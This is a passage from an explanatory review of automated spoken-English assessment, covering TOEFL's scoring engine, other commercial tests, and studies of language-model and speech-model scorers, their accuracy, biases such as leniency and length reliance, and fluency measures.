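| Vocabulary and grammar | Not applicable | Variety of words, use of less common words, grammatical accuracy |
| Organisation | Not applicable | Coherence, use of connectives |

Human raters take over when the engine has low confidence in a score or runs into difficulty, and they regularly check a random sample of answers. Manna and colleagues also write that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, which is hard to reconcile with an engine that does most of the scoring, unless they count the engine as a rater. Ren and Blackhurst (2026), in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, point out that ETS has not published how much humans are involved, so a university cannot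 tell whether a person has heard any of an applicant's answers.

ETS tested the engine on 1,521 spoken responses, each scored by two people. The engine's scores correlated at 0.89 with the average of the two human scores, which Manna and colleagues call strong agreement. *The human–machine correlation in automated speech evaluation* (2026) found a much lower average correlation, 0.654, in a meta-analysis of 67 studies.

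A third human rater would probably have agreed with the first two more closely than the engine did. Given the correlation of 0.96 between human raters, classical test theory predicts a correlation of about 0.97 between another rater and the average of two. After correction for rater error, the engine's scores account for roughly 81% of the variance in true scores, compared with 96% for a single human rater. Replacing human raters reduces accuracy much less in the writing section, where the engine's correlation was 0.86 and another human rater's would probably be about 0.88.

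The correlation of 0.89 also combines the two speaking tasks. Scoring a repeated sentence is presumably easier than scoring an opinion about city life, because software can check the repetition against the original. Agreement on the interview answers alone could therefore be lower.

Manna and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the speaking section, based on field test data for one version of the test. This figure is coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently people perform from one question to the next, so it would not reveal whether the engine consistently underrated a particular accent. The standard error of measurement is 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 6, so a speaker who scores 4 probably has a true score between about 3.6 and 4.4 (two standard errors either way), before any rounding to half bands.

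The reliability of 0.94 is high largely because the section has eleven short answers. If all eleven were equally informative, the Spearman-Brown formula would give a reliability of about 0.59 for a single answer and 0.85 for the four interview answers together. Adding seven repeated sentences is an easy way to raise reliability from 0.85 to 0.94. But each answer is worth up to 5 raw points, so 35 of the 55 points in the speaking section now come from repeating somebody else's words.

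### Duolingo, Pearson and Cambridge

The Duolingo English Test, which people take at home, asks for much longer stretches of original speech. *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025) describes four speaking tasks. Test takers have 90 seconds to describe a photograph, 90 seconds to respond to one written prompt and three minutes to respond to another. They also complete a simulated conversation called Interactive Speaking. The tasks are meant to provide evidence of content, coherence, grammar, vocabulary, fluency and pronunciation.

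In Interactive Speaking, the software transcribes and scores each answer immediately, then uses the result to choose a follow-up question. Duolingo reports that scores on this task correlated slightly better than scores on its monologue tasks with IELTS speaking scores, which a live examiner assigns. The company also found that its AI was as accurate and reliable as trained raters in identifying which key ideas an answer addressed. This is useful evidence about one part of content, though mentioning key ideas is much easier than arguing well for them.

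Duolingo sends a recording of the three-minute answer to the institutions that receive a test taker's results. An admissions officer who doubts the score can listen to the applicant and form their own opinion. The recording is a sensible safeguard as long as someone at the institution listens to it.

Pearson's Versant tests belong to an older line of automated speaking tests that began with PhonePass, a telephone test. They rely heavily on constrained tasks such as repeating sentences. PTE Academic, Pearson's test for university applicants, combines reading aloud and repeating sentences with freer tasks, such as describing an image. Cambridge's Linguaskill also ranges from reading aloud to short presentations. Its scoring engine sends answers to human examiners when confidence in the automated score is low, much as the TOEFL engine does.

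Constrained tasks suit software, as they suited the systems before SpeechRater, because the correct words are known in advance. This makes speech easier to recognize and any departure from those words informative. The disadvantage is that the speaker never has to think of anything to say.

### Argument, interaction and manners

The rubric for Take an Interview requires an answer that addresses the question and elaborates on it, but Ren and Blackhurst found that no feature on ETS's published list measures relevance or elaboration. They warn that the scores may therefore give more weight to linguistic form than to what people communicate. IELTS, a direct competitor of TOEFL, published their analysis, but their comparison matches ETS's own manual.

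The engine may well assess whether interview answers are relevant. Manna and colleagues present their list as examples, and SpeechRater already had content features in 2016. ETS says the scoring of another of its tests, TOEFL ITP Speaking, includes topic coverage. The engine for TOEFL writing also compares answers with the question. ETS could settle the matter by publishing a fuller list.

Argument is harder to score. A feature that counts connectives will give speakers credit for putting "therefore" between two unrelated claims. The choice of tasks matters too. Ren and Blackhurst argue that the relaunched TOEFL no longer requires test takers to construct a chain of reasoned argument, one of the abilities that the Council of Europe lists at level B2. This seems a little harsh, because the later interview questions ask people to defend an opinion, for example on whether cities should create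 more parks. Still, 45 seconds without preparation time leaves room for little more than a reason or two.

The TOEFL interview involves no real interaction. In a sample script that Manna and colleagues reproduce, the recorded interviewer responds to the third answer with "Good points", whatever the test taker has said. Nobody interrupts, misunderstands or asks for an example, so the test gives the scoring engine no evidence of how the speaker would cope. Duolingo's follow-up questions do depend on the previous answer, but Naismith and colleagues themselves observe that a person may manage a conversation face to face and struggle with the same one by phone. By the same reasoning, someone who does well with a computer may not do well in a seminar. Isbell and Crowther (2026), in *Connecting TOEFL Speaking to Speaking at University*, note that graduate students often teach undergraduates and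 work in research groups, where they need to react to other people.

ETS lists no speaking features for social appropriateness, and the speaking rubric does not include politeness. For the email-writing task, however, the engine counts modal verbs and hedging words as signs of politeness.

ETS responds to these criticisms by arguing that many short, varied tasks give a steadier result than one long task. In its view, a single long task yields few score points and depends too much on luck, since a capable writer may struggle with the topic of the essay. Manna and colleagues add that people need to process both the meaning and the form of a sentence to repeat it accurately, and they cite research in which repetition predicted general proficiency and speaking ability. By this reasoning, Listen and Repeat doesn't need to resemble a conversation to measure speaking ability.

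Ren and Blackhurst reply that repetition mainly tests attention, working memory and pronunciation, and that critics had already made this complaint about PhonePass and Versant. Both sides could be right, because repetition may predict speaking ability well among learners who have never practised it for a test. But if it provides most of the points, learners and teachers have good reason to drill it, and learners could get better at repeating sentences without getting better at conversation. Repetition scores would then predict speaking ability less well over time, and agreement between the engine and human raters would not reveal this, because the raters would be scoring the same repeated sentences.

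ETS has published much the same criticism of a competitor. In *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, a report for ETS, Cushing (2025) argued that Duolingo's commitment to automated item generation and scoring limits how fully its test can represent academic language. Cushing considered TOEFL more academic, partly because its speaking tasks required people to combine information from several texts. ETS dropped those tasks when it relaunched the test in 2026.

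## How language models turn a spoken answer into a score

With a language model, developers no longer have to choose and weight features. The model can follow the rubric as instructions, or learn from scored recordings which qualities matter. But its scores are harder to trace than a weighted sum of features.

### The Speak & Improve recordings

Several of these methods are unusually easy to compare because researchers have tried them on the same recordings. The recordings come from *Speak & Improve Corpus 2025* (Knill, Nicholls and colleagues, 2024), which released about 315 hours of speech from a free practice website that the University of Cambridge developed with its partners. Learners answer six short questions about themselves, give an opinion for a minute, describe a process shown in a diagram for another minute, and answer five questions on a single topic. Human annotators give each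 part one score, and the overall score is the average of the four. A score of 2 stands for level A2, 3 for B1, 4 for B2 and 5 for C1, with half points in between.

The collection is cleaner than real-world speech because annotators removed recordings with poor sound or no meaningful answer, and all speakers below A2. About 87% of the part scores in the development set, which researchers use to tune their systems, fall between B1 and the upper half of B2, so good results on this test are weak evidence of how well a system scores beginners or very advanced speakers. The same person may also appear in both the training and the test recordings, because the website had too little information about its users to keep them apart. A system might score such a person more accurately than someone whose speech was not in its training data.

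The training set has 6,640 submissions, many of them incomplete tests. The results below come from 300 complete tests in a separate evaluation set, unless stated otherwise.

### Scoring a transcript with written descriptors

In *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs*, Bannò, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could apply the descriptions of ability that the Council of Europe wrote for human examiners. They used Qwen 2.5 72B, a text model from Alibaba that anyone can download, and gave it no scored examples.

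Their system starts by transcribing the answer with the small version of Whisper. In *Speak & Improve Challenge 2025*, Qian, Knill and colleagues (2024) counted 10.4 wrong, missing or extra words per 100 spoken when this version transcribed the development recordings. Whisper also tends to leave out hesitations and false starts. It might turn the opening of the phone-shop answer into "Last year I was in a phone shop, and a man came in, very angry, because his repair was late", which is more fluent than what the candidate said.

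The system then presents the transcript to the model with one set of descriptors at a time. There are ten sets:

- general linguistic range
- vocabulary range
- vocabulary control
- grammatical accuracy
- sociolinguistic appropriateness
- flexibility
- thematic development
- coherence and cohesion
- fluency
- propositional precision, meaning how exactly the speaker conveys information

Bannò and colleagues left out pronunciation because a transcript contains no evidence of it. None of the ten sets directly covers whether the speaker answered the question, so an irrelevant answer in good English could score well.

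For each criterion, the model chooses the best-fitting descriptor from a list of lettered options in the prompt, usually A to F. Because language models can favour an option for its position in a list, the researchers put the descriptors in three random orders while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. The description of B1 might be option A in one prompt and option E in another.

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or symbol. The system reads the probabilities of the option letters directly, rescales them to add up to 1, and multiplies each probability by the number of its level. Suppose the model assigns 0.1 to A2, 0.5 to B1, 0.3 to B2 and 0.1 to C1:

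> Score = (0.1 × 2) + (0.5 × 3) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.1 × 5) = 3.4

The most probable level is B1, so a system that used only the top choice would return 3. The weighted average also reflects how probable the other levels were. If the first and third probabilities changed places, B1 would still be the top choice but the score would drop to 3.0. One drawback is that uncertainty pulls scores towards the middle. A model that assigned the same probability to all six levels would give both the best and worst speakers 3.5.

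The model scores ten criteria in three orders, which gives 30 scores for each part of the test. The system averages these scores, then averages the results for the four parts, so an overall score is based on at least 120 separate judgments.

Descriptor order mattered a lot for some criteria and hardly at all for others. Bannò and colleagues measured its effect with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they do not overlap.

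| Criterion | Average divergence between orders |
|---|---|
| Propositional precision | 0.03 |
| Vocabulary control | 0.06 |
| Flexibility | 0.07 |
| Vocabulary range | 0.08 |
| Fluency | 0.08 |
| Thematic development | 0.15 |
| Coherence and cohesion | 0.16 |
| Grammatical accuracy | 0.25 |
| General linguistic range | 0.31 |
| Sociolinguistic appropriateness | 0.42 |

These divergences ignore the order of the levels, so moving all the probability from B1 to B2 counts as much as moving it from A1 to C2. A divergence of 0.42 could therefore mean a small or a large change in the score. But it does show that the model's judgment of sociolinguistic appropriateness, the closest of the ten criteria to politeness, depended heavily on something unrelated to the speaker. Averaging over three orders reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

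The final scores correlated with the human scores at 0.761. The researchers also trained a text grader based on BERT, a much smaller language model from Google, on the Speak & Improve training set, and its scores correlated at only 0.727. So a general model with good instructions did at least as well as a small one trained on thousands of scored tests. Both text methods had higher correlations on the development set, 0.806 and 0.753, and Bannò and colleagues do not know why the correlations dropped.

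Bannò and colleagues then used a regression to give the ten criteria different weights in each part of the test, which raised the correlation slightly, to 0.771. They interpret the weights as evidence of what each task demands. Fluency, for example, has the largest weight in the short personal questions, and coherence has the largest in the questions on a single topic. But propositional precision has a negative weight in all four parts, as if greater precision lowered the score. SpeechRater's developers had the same problem with overlapping features, and it makes the individual weights hard to trust.

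Scored examples in the prompt may improve transcript-based scoring. In *Enhancing second language speaking assessment*, Voskoboinik, von Zansen and colleagues (2025) used language models to score learners of Finnish and Finland Swedish, two languages with few scored recordings to train on. The models scored answers significantly better when the prompt included human-graded examples from several proficiency levels than when it had one example or none. Maity and colleagues, who used older models, saw no substantial gain from examples in their mock interviews. Voskoboinik and colleagues also found that automatic transcripts worked as well as human ones, so scoring practice answers may not need a human transcriber.

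### Scoring the recording itself

A speech language model takes audio as input instead of a transcript. It combines a speech encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers, with a language model. Whisper's encoder, which several of these systems use, turns 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 lists, or 50 per second. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model can then process the sound and the written instructions as a single sequence.

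In *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They prompted it with six descriptors from the Council of Europe, labelled A to F, and told it to answer with a single letter. They calculated the score from the probabilities of the letters, as Bannò and colleagues did.

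Without training, the model scored answers poorly. When Ma and colleagues tested it on the last part of Cambridge's Linguaskill test, it mostly selected C or D, the two middle options. On general English, its top choices correlated with human scores at 0.178, and the weighted averages at 0.371.

They then fine-tuned it on recordings with human scores. For each recording, the training program calculates the weighted average and squares its difference from the human score. If the average is 3.4 and the human score is 4, the loss is 0.6² = 0.36, and the program adjusts the model to reduce the loss. It keeps the original parameters fixed and adjusts only about 10 million added ones, less than 0.2% of the model, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.371 to 0.892.

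After training on more than 31,000 submissions, the fine-tuned speech language model reached 0.954 on the full Linguaskill test, and a BERT grader working from transcripts reached 0.942. The gap was much wider when both were trained on the smaller Speak & Improve collection, where the speech language model reached 0.833 on the development set and the BERT grader reached 0.753. The speech language model therefore seems most useful to developers who have few scored recordings.

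Ma and colleagues also trained graders only on recordings of people reading sentences aloud, then tested them on the whole exam, which is mostly free speech. The speech language model still reached 0.911. They take this as a sign that it can assess grammar and word choice. A simpler explanation is that people who pronounce English well when they read usually also have better grammar when they talk, so a model could get a high correlation from pronunciation and pace alone. The BERT grader's result supports this explanation. It reached 0.888 after training only on transcripts of the read-aloud sentences, which differ because of misreadings and recognition errors, not because of what the speakers chose to say.

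### Scoring a whole test at once

Qwen2-Audio accepts audio inputs of at most 30 seconds, so Ma and colleagues had to cut each one-minute answer in half, train the model to predict the full score from either half, and average the two predictions. Because the model never processed the halves together, it could not penalize a speaker for contradicting in the second half what they had said in the first. Human annotators, by contrast, listen to all the answers in a part before scoring that part.

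Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Session-Level Spoken Language Assessment with a Multimodal Foundation Model via Multi-Target Learning*, avoided this by using Phi-4-Multimodal, a Microsoft model that accepts much longer inputs. Their system takes all of a learner's answers and the task prompts, and returns five scores in one pass, one for each part and one overall. A separate Whisper encoder summarises the acoustic evidence of proficiency, and the system places this summary at the start of the sequence.

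The error fell from 0.412 points for an earlier Phi-4 system that scored each answer separately to 0.362 for the session-level one, and to 0.360 with the acoustic summary. Lin, Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning across answers, but the two systems also differed in other ways. Lin, Lo and colleagues (2025) report in *The NTNU System at the S&I Challenge 2025 SLA Open Track* that they limited the earlier system to 150 training examples per half level and 30 seconds of audio per answer, so some of the gain may come from more training data. A fairer comparison is with the group's four separate Phi-4 graders, one for each part, which had an error of 0.389. Scoring the whole session still looks better, but the gap is 0.027 points, about half as large.

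The earlier system does show what audio adds, because the researchers trained three versions that differed only in their input. The correlation was 0.759 with transcripts alone, 0.793 with audio alone and 0.796 with both. Bannò and colleagues reached 0.761 without any training, almost the same as the transcript-only figure, which suggests that both results may be near the limit of how well a scorer can do with a Whisper transcript.

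### Results on the 300 evaluation tests

The systems line up as follows. The error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), in points on the Speak & Improve scale.

| System | Input | Trained on Speak & Improve scores? | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official text baseline (BERT) | Transcript | Yes | 0.440 | 0.726 |
| Qwen 2.5 with ten sets of descriptors | Transcript | No | Not reported | 0.761 |
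| Fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio | Audio | Yes | Not reported | 0.821 |
| Perezoso, the challenge winner | Audio, transcript and hand-built features | Yes | 0.364 | 0.826 |
| Session-level Phi-4 | Audio | Yes | 0.360 | 0.827 |

The reported errors and correlations together imply that the human scores have a standard deviation of about 0.64, so giving every learner the average score would produce an error of the same size. The text baseline reduces that error by a little under a third, and the best systems reduce it by a little under half.

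Perezoso won a public competition on these recordings in 2025 without a modern large language model. It uses linear regression to combine scores from graders built on Whisper and BERT with hand-built measures of rhythm and vocabulary, much as SpeechRater combines its features. Its method comes directly from the earlier feature-based systems, and it did as well as any system based on a speech language model.

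The session-level model beat Perezoso by 0.004 points of error and 0.001 of correlation, differences far too small to show which is better with only 300 tests. The correlation of 0.827 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.86. Since both systems scored the same learners, their difference is more certain than that interval suggests, but even if their errors were correlated at 0.95, the gap would be less than one standard error. Other measures don't consistently favor either system. The session-level model was within half a point of the human score for eight more learners than Perezoso was, but it was wrong by more than a full point for three learners, compared with one for Perezoso.

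Chance differences between training runs can matter more than a system's design. In *CASA*, Phan, Lähteenmäki and colleagues (2026) later reported an error of 0.358 and a correlation of 0.829 with a system about half the size of the session-level model. CASA combines a Whisper encoder with a small text model and three simple measures of fluency: duration, speech rate and the proportion of silence. The researchers trained it ten times and got errors from 0.357 to 0.377, a range five times as wide as the gap between Perezoso and the session-level model. A variant with a faster learning rate scored 0.350 on its first run, which would have been a record, but later runs were as poor as 0.402. Phan and colleagues sensibly do not claim that CASA is more accurate than its rivals. Developers who train a system only once cannot tell whether a low error is due to the design or to chance.

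Model size made little difference either. An earlier system by some of the same researchers used only a small Whisper encoder and had less than a thirtieth of the session-level model's parameters, and its error was 0.372. CASA did not improve with a larger text model or a larger encoder.

One possible reason is that the human scores set the limit. Knill and colleagues don't report how closely two annotators agree on these recordings, so nobody can calculate the ceiling from their account. If the overall scores have a reliability of 0.80, a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of 0.89, which leaves room for better systems. At a reliability of 0.70, it would reach only 0.84, and the best systems are almost there. Paying a second group of annotators to rescore the 300 tests would probably teach researchers more than building another system with an error of 0.357.

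An average error also doesn't show where a system fails. CASA's error was 0.29 points for learners at B2 and 0.35 at B1, but 0.55 at both A2 and C1, where there were few learners to train or test on. Switching to a version of Whisper that writes down every hesitation and false start cut the error at A2 to 0.49, presumably because weaker speakers' mistakes stayed in the transcript. The same change raised the error at C1 to 0.62. For a teacher who wants to find the weakest speakers in a class, the error at A2 matters more than the overall error of 0.358.

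### Scores that follow the length of an answer

A feature as simple as the length of an answer can also correlate highly with human scores. In *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) found that the number of words in an answer had a rank correlation of 0.659 with the human score on the evaluation set, though this figure is not strictly comparable with the correlations for overall test scores.

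Better speakers say more in a minute, so some relationship between score and length is legitimate. But if a system's scores follow length more closely than human scores do, learners could gain marks just by talking longer. Gao, Gales and Knill found this closer link to length in both systems they fine-tuned, one for transcripts and one for audio. They cite a study in which someone tried to fool an automated essay scorer by repeating the same paragraphs 37 times. The software gave the essay the highest possible score, while the human reader gave it the lowest.

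In a feature-based system, developers could simply reduce the weight on length. A fine-tuned language model has no such weight to change, since it picks up length indirectly from the text or sound. The researchers instead changed what they rewarded in training:

> quantity to maximise = correlation with human scores − λ × correlation with answer length

For audio, they measured length as speaking time. A larger λ (lambda) makes the system rely less on length. Developers can raise it until the system's scores follow length only as closely as human scores do, or raise it further to discourage cheating, with some loss of accuracy. The method works only for shortcuts that developers have thought to measure, so they must again choose some features, as they did with older systems.

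### Audio models without training

A company that wants to score speech cheaply might skip fine-tuning and send recordings to a general audio model with a rubric. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested this in *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech*, with very poor results. They gave Qwen2-Audio 5,000 recordings of Mandarin speakers reading English sentences, from the public Speechocean762 collection. The prompt contained the sentence the speaker was supposed to read and a rubric with scores from 0 to 10. Five experts had already scored each recording.

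The model's fluency scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores (0.053), and no criterion had a correlation above 0.21. The model gave an average fluency score of 7.59 to recordings that the experts scored 7 or higher, and 7.55 to the rest. The experts gave 863 recordings a pronunciation accuracy score of 6 or lower, and the model gave none of them a score that low.

The same study nevertheless describes "strong agreement" within two points, because 89.5% of the fluency scores were that close. This measure is very generous, since most of the experts' scores are fairly high and a program that gave everyone an 8 without processing the recordings would also do well.

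The Radboud researchers suggest that such models may avoid low scores because developers train them to be helpful and polite, and that their training data may contain little poor pronunciation. In later work they call this a "niceness bias". Uehara likewise writes that untrained audio models have repeatedly over-scored delivery. But niceness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because this model barely gave better speakers higher scores. A rater that was merely generous would still do so, as the Generous program did with the job candidates.

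Larger commercial models do better, but still not well. In *OpenEnded*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected answers from Mandarin speakers practising English with a chatbot, and had three annotators score 1,000 of the answers from 1 to 5. They then tested two of Google's Gemini models zero-shot.

| Criterion | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Agreement among annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
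| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Fluency | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Prosody | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The Gemini columns show correlations with the human scores. Rater error cannot explain values this low, because if alpha is taken as the reliability of one annotator, a perfect scorer would correlate with the average of three annotators at more than 0.90 on every criterion. Gemini 2.0 gave mostly middling scores and rarely a 1 or a 5. In a pilot study, adding the annotators' rubric to the prompt did not help, so the researchers left it out.

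Gemini's scores were still useful as training material. Chen, Zhou and colleagues used the scores that Gemini 2.0 gave to almost 9,000 other answers to train a small speech model called VoxPA. On fluency, VoxPA's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.70, compared with 0.45 for Gemini's. VoxPA could outperform Gemini because random errors in the training scores largely cancel out over thousands of examples. It therefore learns what Gemini consistently gets right, though it would also learn Gemini's consistent mistakes.

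Both Gemini models were already old when the study appeared in September 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the audio models released in late 2026, which may well be much better at scoring speech. But Gemini 2.5 did not clearly improve on Gemini 2.0 in this study, despite being stronger in general, so a buyer should ask for a newer model's results on scored speech rather than assume it is a better rater.

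### Fine-tuning with a rubric

Qwen2-Audio, which had performed very poorly without fine-tuning, improved greatly after it. In *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs*, the Radboud researchers fine-tuned the model on half of the Speechocean762 recordings and tested it on the other half. The prompt again included a rubric but no longer included the target sentence.

They compared five ways of training. The simplest sorted recordings into five categories from "very poor" to "very good" and treated every mistake as equally bad, so confusing the two extremes cost no more than confusing neighbours. The next two predicted a number, first with a separate model for each criterion and then with one model for all three criteria. The last two also predicted how uncertain each score was. For these, the training program minimises a quantity of this form:

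> loss = (human score − predicted score)² / (2 × predicted variance) + ½ × ln(predicted variance)

The formula favors a low predicted variance, which means high confidence, only when the prediction is close to the correct score. If a prediction is wrong by 2 points, the loss is 2.0 with a predicted variance of 1 and about 1.2 with a variance of 4. If it is wrong by only half a point, the loss is about 0.1 with a variance of 1 and about 0.7 with a variance of 4.

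The best version was trained on all five experts' individual scores and added their disagreement to the squared error, so the model learns to be less certain about recordings that human listeners score differently. A testing programme could use these uncertainty estimates to decide which answers to send to a person, as the TOEFL and Linguaskill engines already do when confidence is low.

| Criterion | Correlation with the experts' average | Agreement with one expert (QWK) | Agreement between two experts (QWK) |
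|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Prosody | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model's scores agreed with individual experts' scores about as well as the experts' scores agreed with each other, so it is roughly as good as one more expert but not as good as the panel of five. It was weakest on accuracy, the criterion on which the experts agreed most. The Radboud researchers point out that software has long been better at measuring timing than at judging individual sounds. Even after fine-tuning, the model still tended to avoid low scores. It gave mostly scores between 5 and 8, and rarely or never gave the lowest scores or a 10.

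It is hard to say how much the rubric helped, or whether it helped at all, because all five versions included it. The prompt contained a rubric both when fluency scores correlated at 0.05 and when they correlated at 0.85, so the difference came from the training examples. The speakers were also reading aloud, so these results don't show whether a model can follow somebody's argument.

### Whether written reasons match the scores

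Language models can explain their scores in words, which feature-based systems can do only with pre-written messages. But an explanation that sounds sensible can still be wrong about the recording, which makes it useless to a learner. It can also fail to reflect how the model reached the score, which is what an auditor needs to know.

In June 2026, the Radboud group studied such explanations in *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2-Audio to label a sentence for accuracy, fluency and prosody, label each word and sound for accuracy, and then write a short rationale. To counter the bias towards high scores, they also trained the model to prefer an answer with the experts' labels over one with altered labels. About 88% of the alterations lowered the label.

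Researchers used a second language model to classify the tone of nearly 2,000 of Qwen2-Audio's rationales as negative, neutral or positive. When Qwen2-Audio had given a negative label for accuracy, 88% of its rationales were negative and none were positive. But when the experts had given a negative label, only 45% of the rationales were negative, while 47% were neutral and 8% were positive. The rationales fit the model's own scores well and repeat its leniency towards weak speakers.

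The second language model also picked out which criteria, words and sounds each rationale mentioned. The researchers then checked whether those comments matched the labels.

| What the rationale mentions | Rationales with such a comment | Correlation with the model's own labels | Correlation with the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the sentence | 1,826 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Fluency | 1,940 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
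| Prosody | 1,905 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| A particular word | 256 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A particular sound | 173 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

General comments correlate highly with the model's labels, but this does not show that the stated reasons led to the scores. The model writes its labels first and the rationale last, so it can produce a matching explanation just by putting the labels into a sentence. A stronger test would be to change the recording. If a rationale attributes a low score to long pauses, shortening the pauses should raise the score. If the score stays the same, the pauses were probably not the reason.

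Specific comments are much less reliable. They were rare, and those about individual sounds were almost unrelated to the experts' judgments. One rationale, "The word TROOPS has a slight error in the second letter", is about spelling, although the speaker was reading aloud from a text included in the prompt. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes works from the text instead of the sound. They also caution that the figures for words and sounds are approximate because of the automatic extraction.

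Remarks about frequent hesitation agree moderately well with expert opinion, so a learner could reasonably use them as a starting point for practice. Advice to correct a particular sound would be more useful if it were right, but this model often advises learners to correct sounds they already pronounce acceptably.

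## Scoring fluency

Fluency in the narrow sense is mostly about timing, so software can measure much of it without a language model. Researchers distinguish utterance fluency, the timing of the speech itself, from perceived fluency, how fluent it sounds to listeners. Scoring systems normally predict perceived fluency from utterance fluency.

### Speed, breakdown and repair

Utterance fluency has three parts. Speed is how quickly a person talks between pauses. Breakdown covers silent pauses and pauses filled with "um" or "uh". Repair covers repetitions, self-corrections and false starts. Skehan and Tavakoli found evidence for this division in the early 2000s, and *Assessment of second language fluency*, a timeline of research in the field, lists later work that supports it.

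Suppose software times the start of the phone-shop answer like this, with silences in seconds:

> "So, um (0.5) last year I was in a phone shop (0.5) and a man came in, very angry, because (2.0) because his repair was late."

The extract has 23 words, counting the "um", and lasts 11.5 seconds, including 3 seconds of silence. The silences divide it into four runs, or stretches of speech between pauses. The table shows the usual measures for this extract. Its last column gives each measure's average correlation with listeners' fluency ratings, from *The Relationship Between Utterance and Perceived Fluency* (Suzuki, Kormos and Uchihara, 2021), a meta-analysis of 22 studies of second-language speakers.

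| Measure | Part of fluency | Calculation | Result | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech rate | Speed and breakdown | 23 words / 11.5 s | 120 words a minute | 0.76 |
| Mean length of run | Speed and breakdown | 23 words / 4 runs | 5.75 words | 0.72 |
| Articulation rate | Speed | 23 words / 8.5 s of speech | 162 words a minute | 0.62 |
| Pause frequency | Breakdown | 3 pauses / 11.5 s | 16 a minute | −0.59 |
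| Mean pause length | Breakdown | 3 s / 3 pauses | 1 second | −0.46 |
| Pause ratio | Breakdown | 3 s / 11.5 s | 0.26 | Not included |
| Repair rate | Repair | 1 repetition / 11.5 s | 5 a minute | −0.20 |

Researchers often count syllables instead of words. Many ignore silences shorter than a quarter of a second, because these are less likely to come from trouble finding a word or building a sentence.

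Speech rate equals articulation rate multiplied by the share of time spent speaking (162 × 0.74 = 120). Combining speed and pausing probably helps speech rate predict ratings, but makes it less useful to a learner. Someone who talks slowly without stopping can have the same speech rate as someone who talks fast and stops often, but they need different advice.

Pauses inside a clause correlated more strongly with ratings (−0.72) than pauses between clauses (−0.48). The silence after "because" would therefore probably lower the candidate's score more than an equally long one after "shop". Silent pauses also correlated much more strongly with ratings (−0.57) than filled ones (−0.24).

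Repairs, such as self-corrections and repetitions, hardly affected ratings. Suzuki and colleagues cite evidence that people make these about as often in their second language as in their first, so a scorer that deducts marks for every self-correction may be penalising a personal habit.

All these figures come from monologues. The researchers left out dialogues because the average correlation between timing and ratings there was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That result comes from only six groups of speakers, but it is a reason to be cautious about scoring job interviews or conversations with patients by timing alone. Among monologues, the correlation was stronger for controlled tasks such as reading aloud (0.74) than for free speech (just over 0.50).

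Timing is also less closely linked to general language ability than to perceived fluency. *Diving Deep Into the Relationship Between Speech Fluency and Second Language Proficiency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 71 studies, found correlations with proficiency of 0.55 for speed, −0.33 for breakdown and −0.11 for repair.

### What a clean transcript leaves out

A recogniser that drops "so", "um" and the repeated "because" from the phone-shop extract keeps 20 of the 23 words but loses almost all evidence of hesitation, because it drops the silences too.

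Developers often design recognisers to leave out disfluencies because most customers want readable text. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, McGuire (2025) tested five recognisers on recordings of 22 L2 speakers telling a story about two people who mix up their suitcases. The recordings contained 157 fillers and 40 repetitions. McGuire set each recogniser to keep disfluencies if it had that option.

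| Recogniser | Fillers written, relative to fillers spoken | Repetitions kept |
|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-2 | 99% | 22.5% |
| RevAI V2 | 97% | 80% |
| Speechmatics Ursa 2 | 84% | 65% |
| Deepgram Nova-2 | 71% | 77.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 41% | 62.5% |

The filler column makes some systems look better than they are because it also counts fillers that nobody said. For some recordings, a system wrote up to 2.5 times as many fillers as the speaker had used.

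Whisper has no setting for disfluencies, and by default it transcribed only 2.5% of the fillers. That rose to 41% when McGuire gave it a prompt containing "um uh" and a few words from the story. Other prompts made it add words that speakers never said. One transcript ended with a YouTube-style goodbye to viewers, which a scorer could have marked down as irrelevant.

Those recognisers date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones can have the same problem. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR wrote only 6.6% of the fillers ("um" or "uh") in a set of recorded meetings. The recogniser had usually detected the fillers, but it typically ranked them second or third, behind the next real word. Kim built a small add-on that reads the recogniser's internal values and inserts the missing fillers. This raised the share written to 74%, and 93% of the fillers in the output were correct. The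 same approach failed for repetitions, which the recogniser had already merged into single words.

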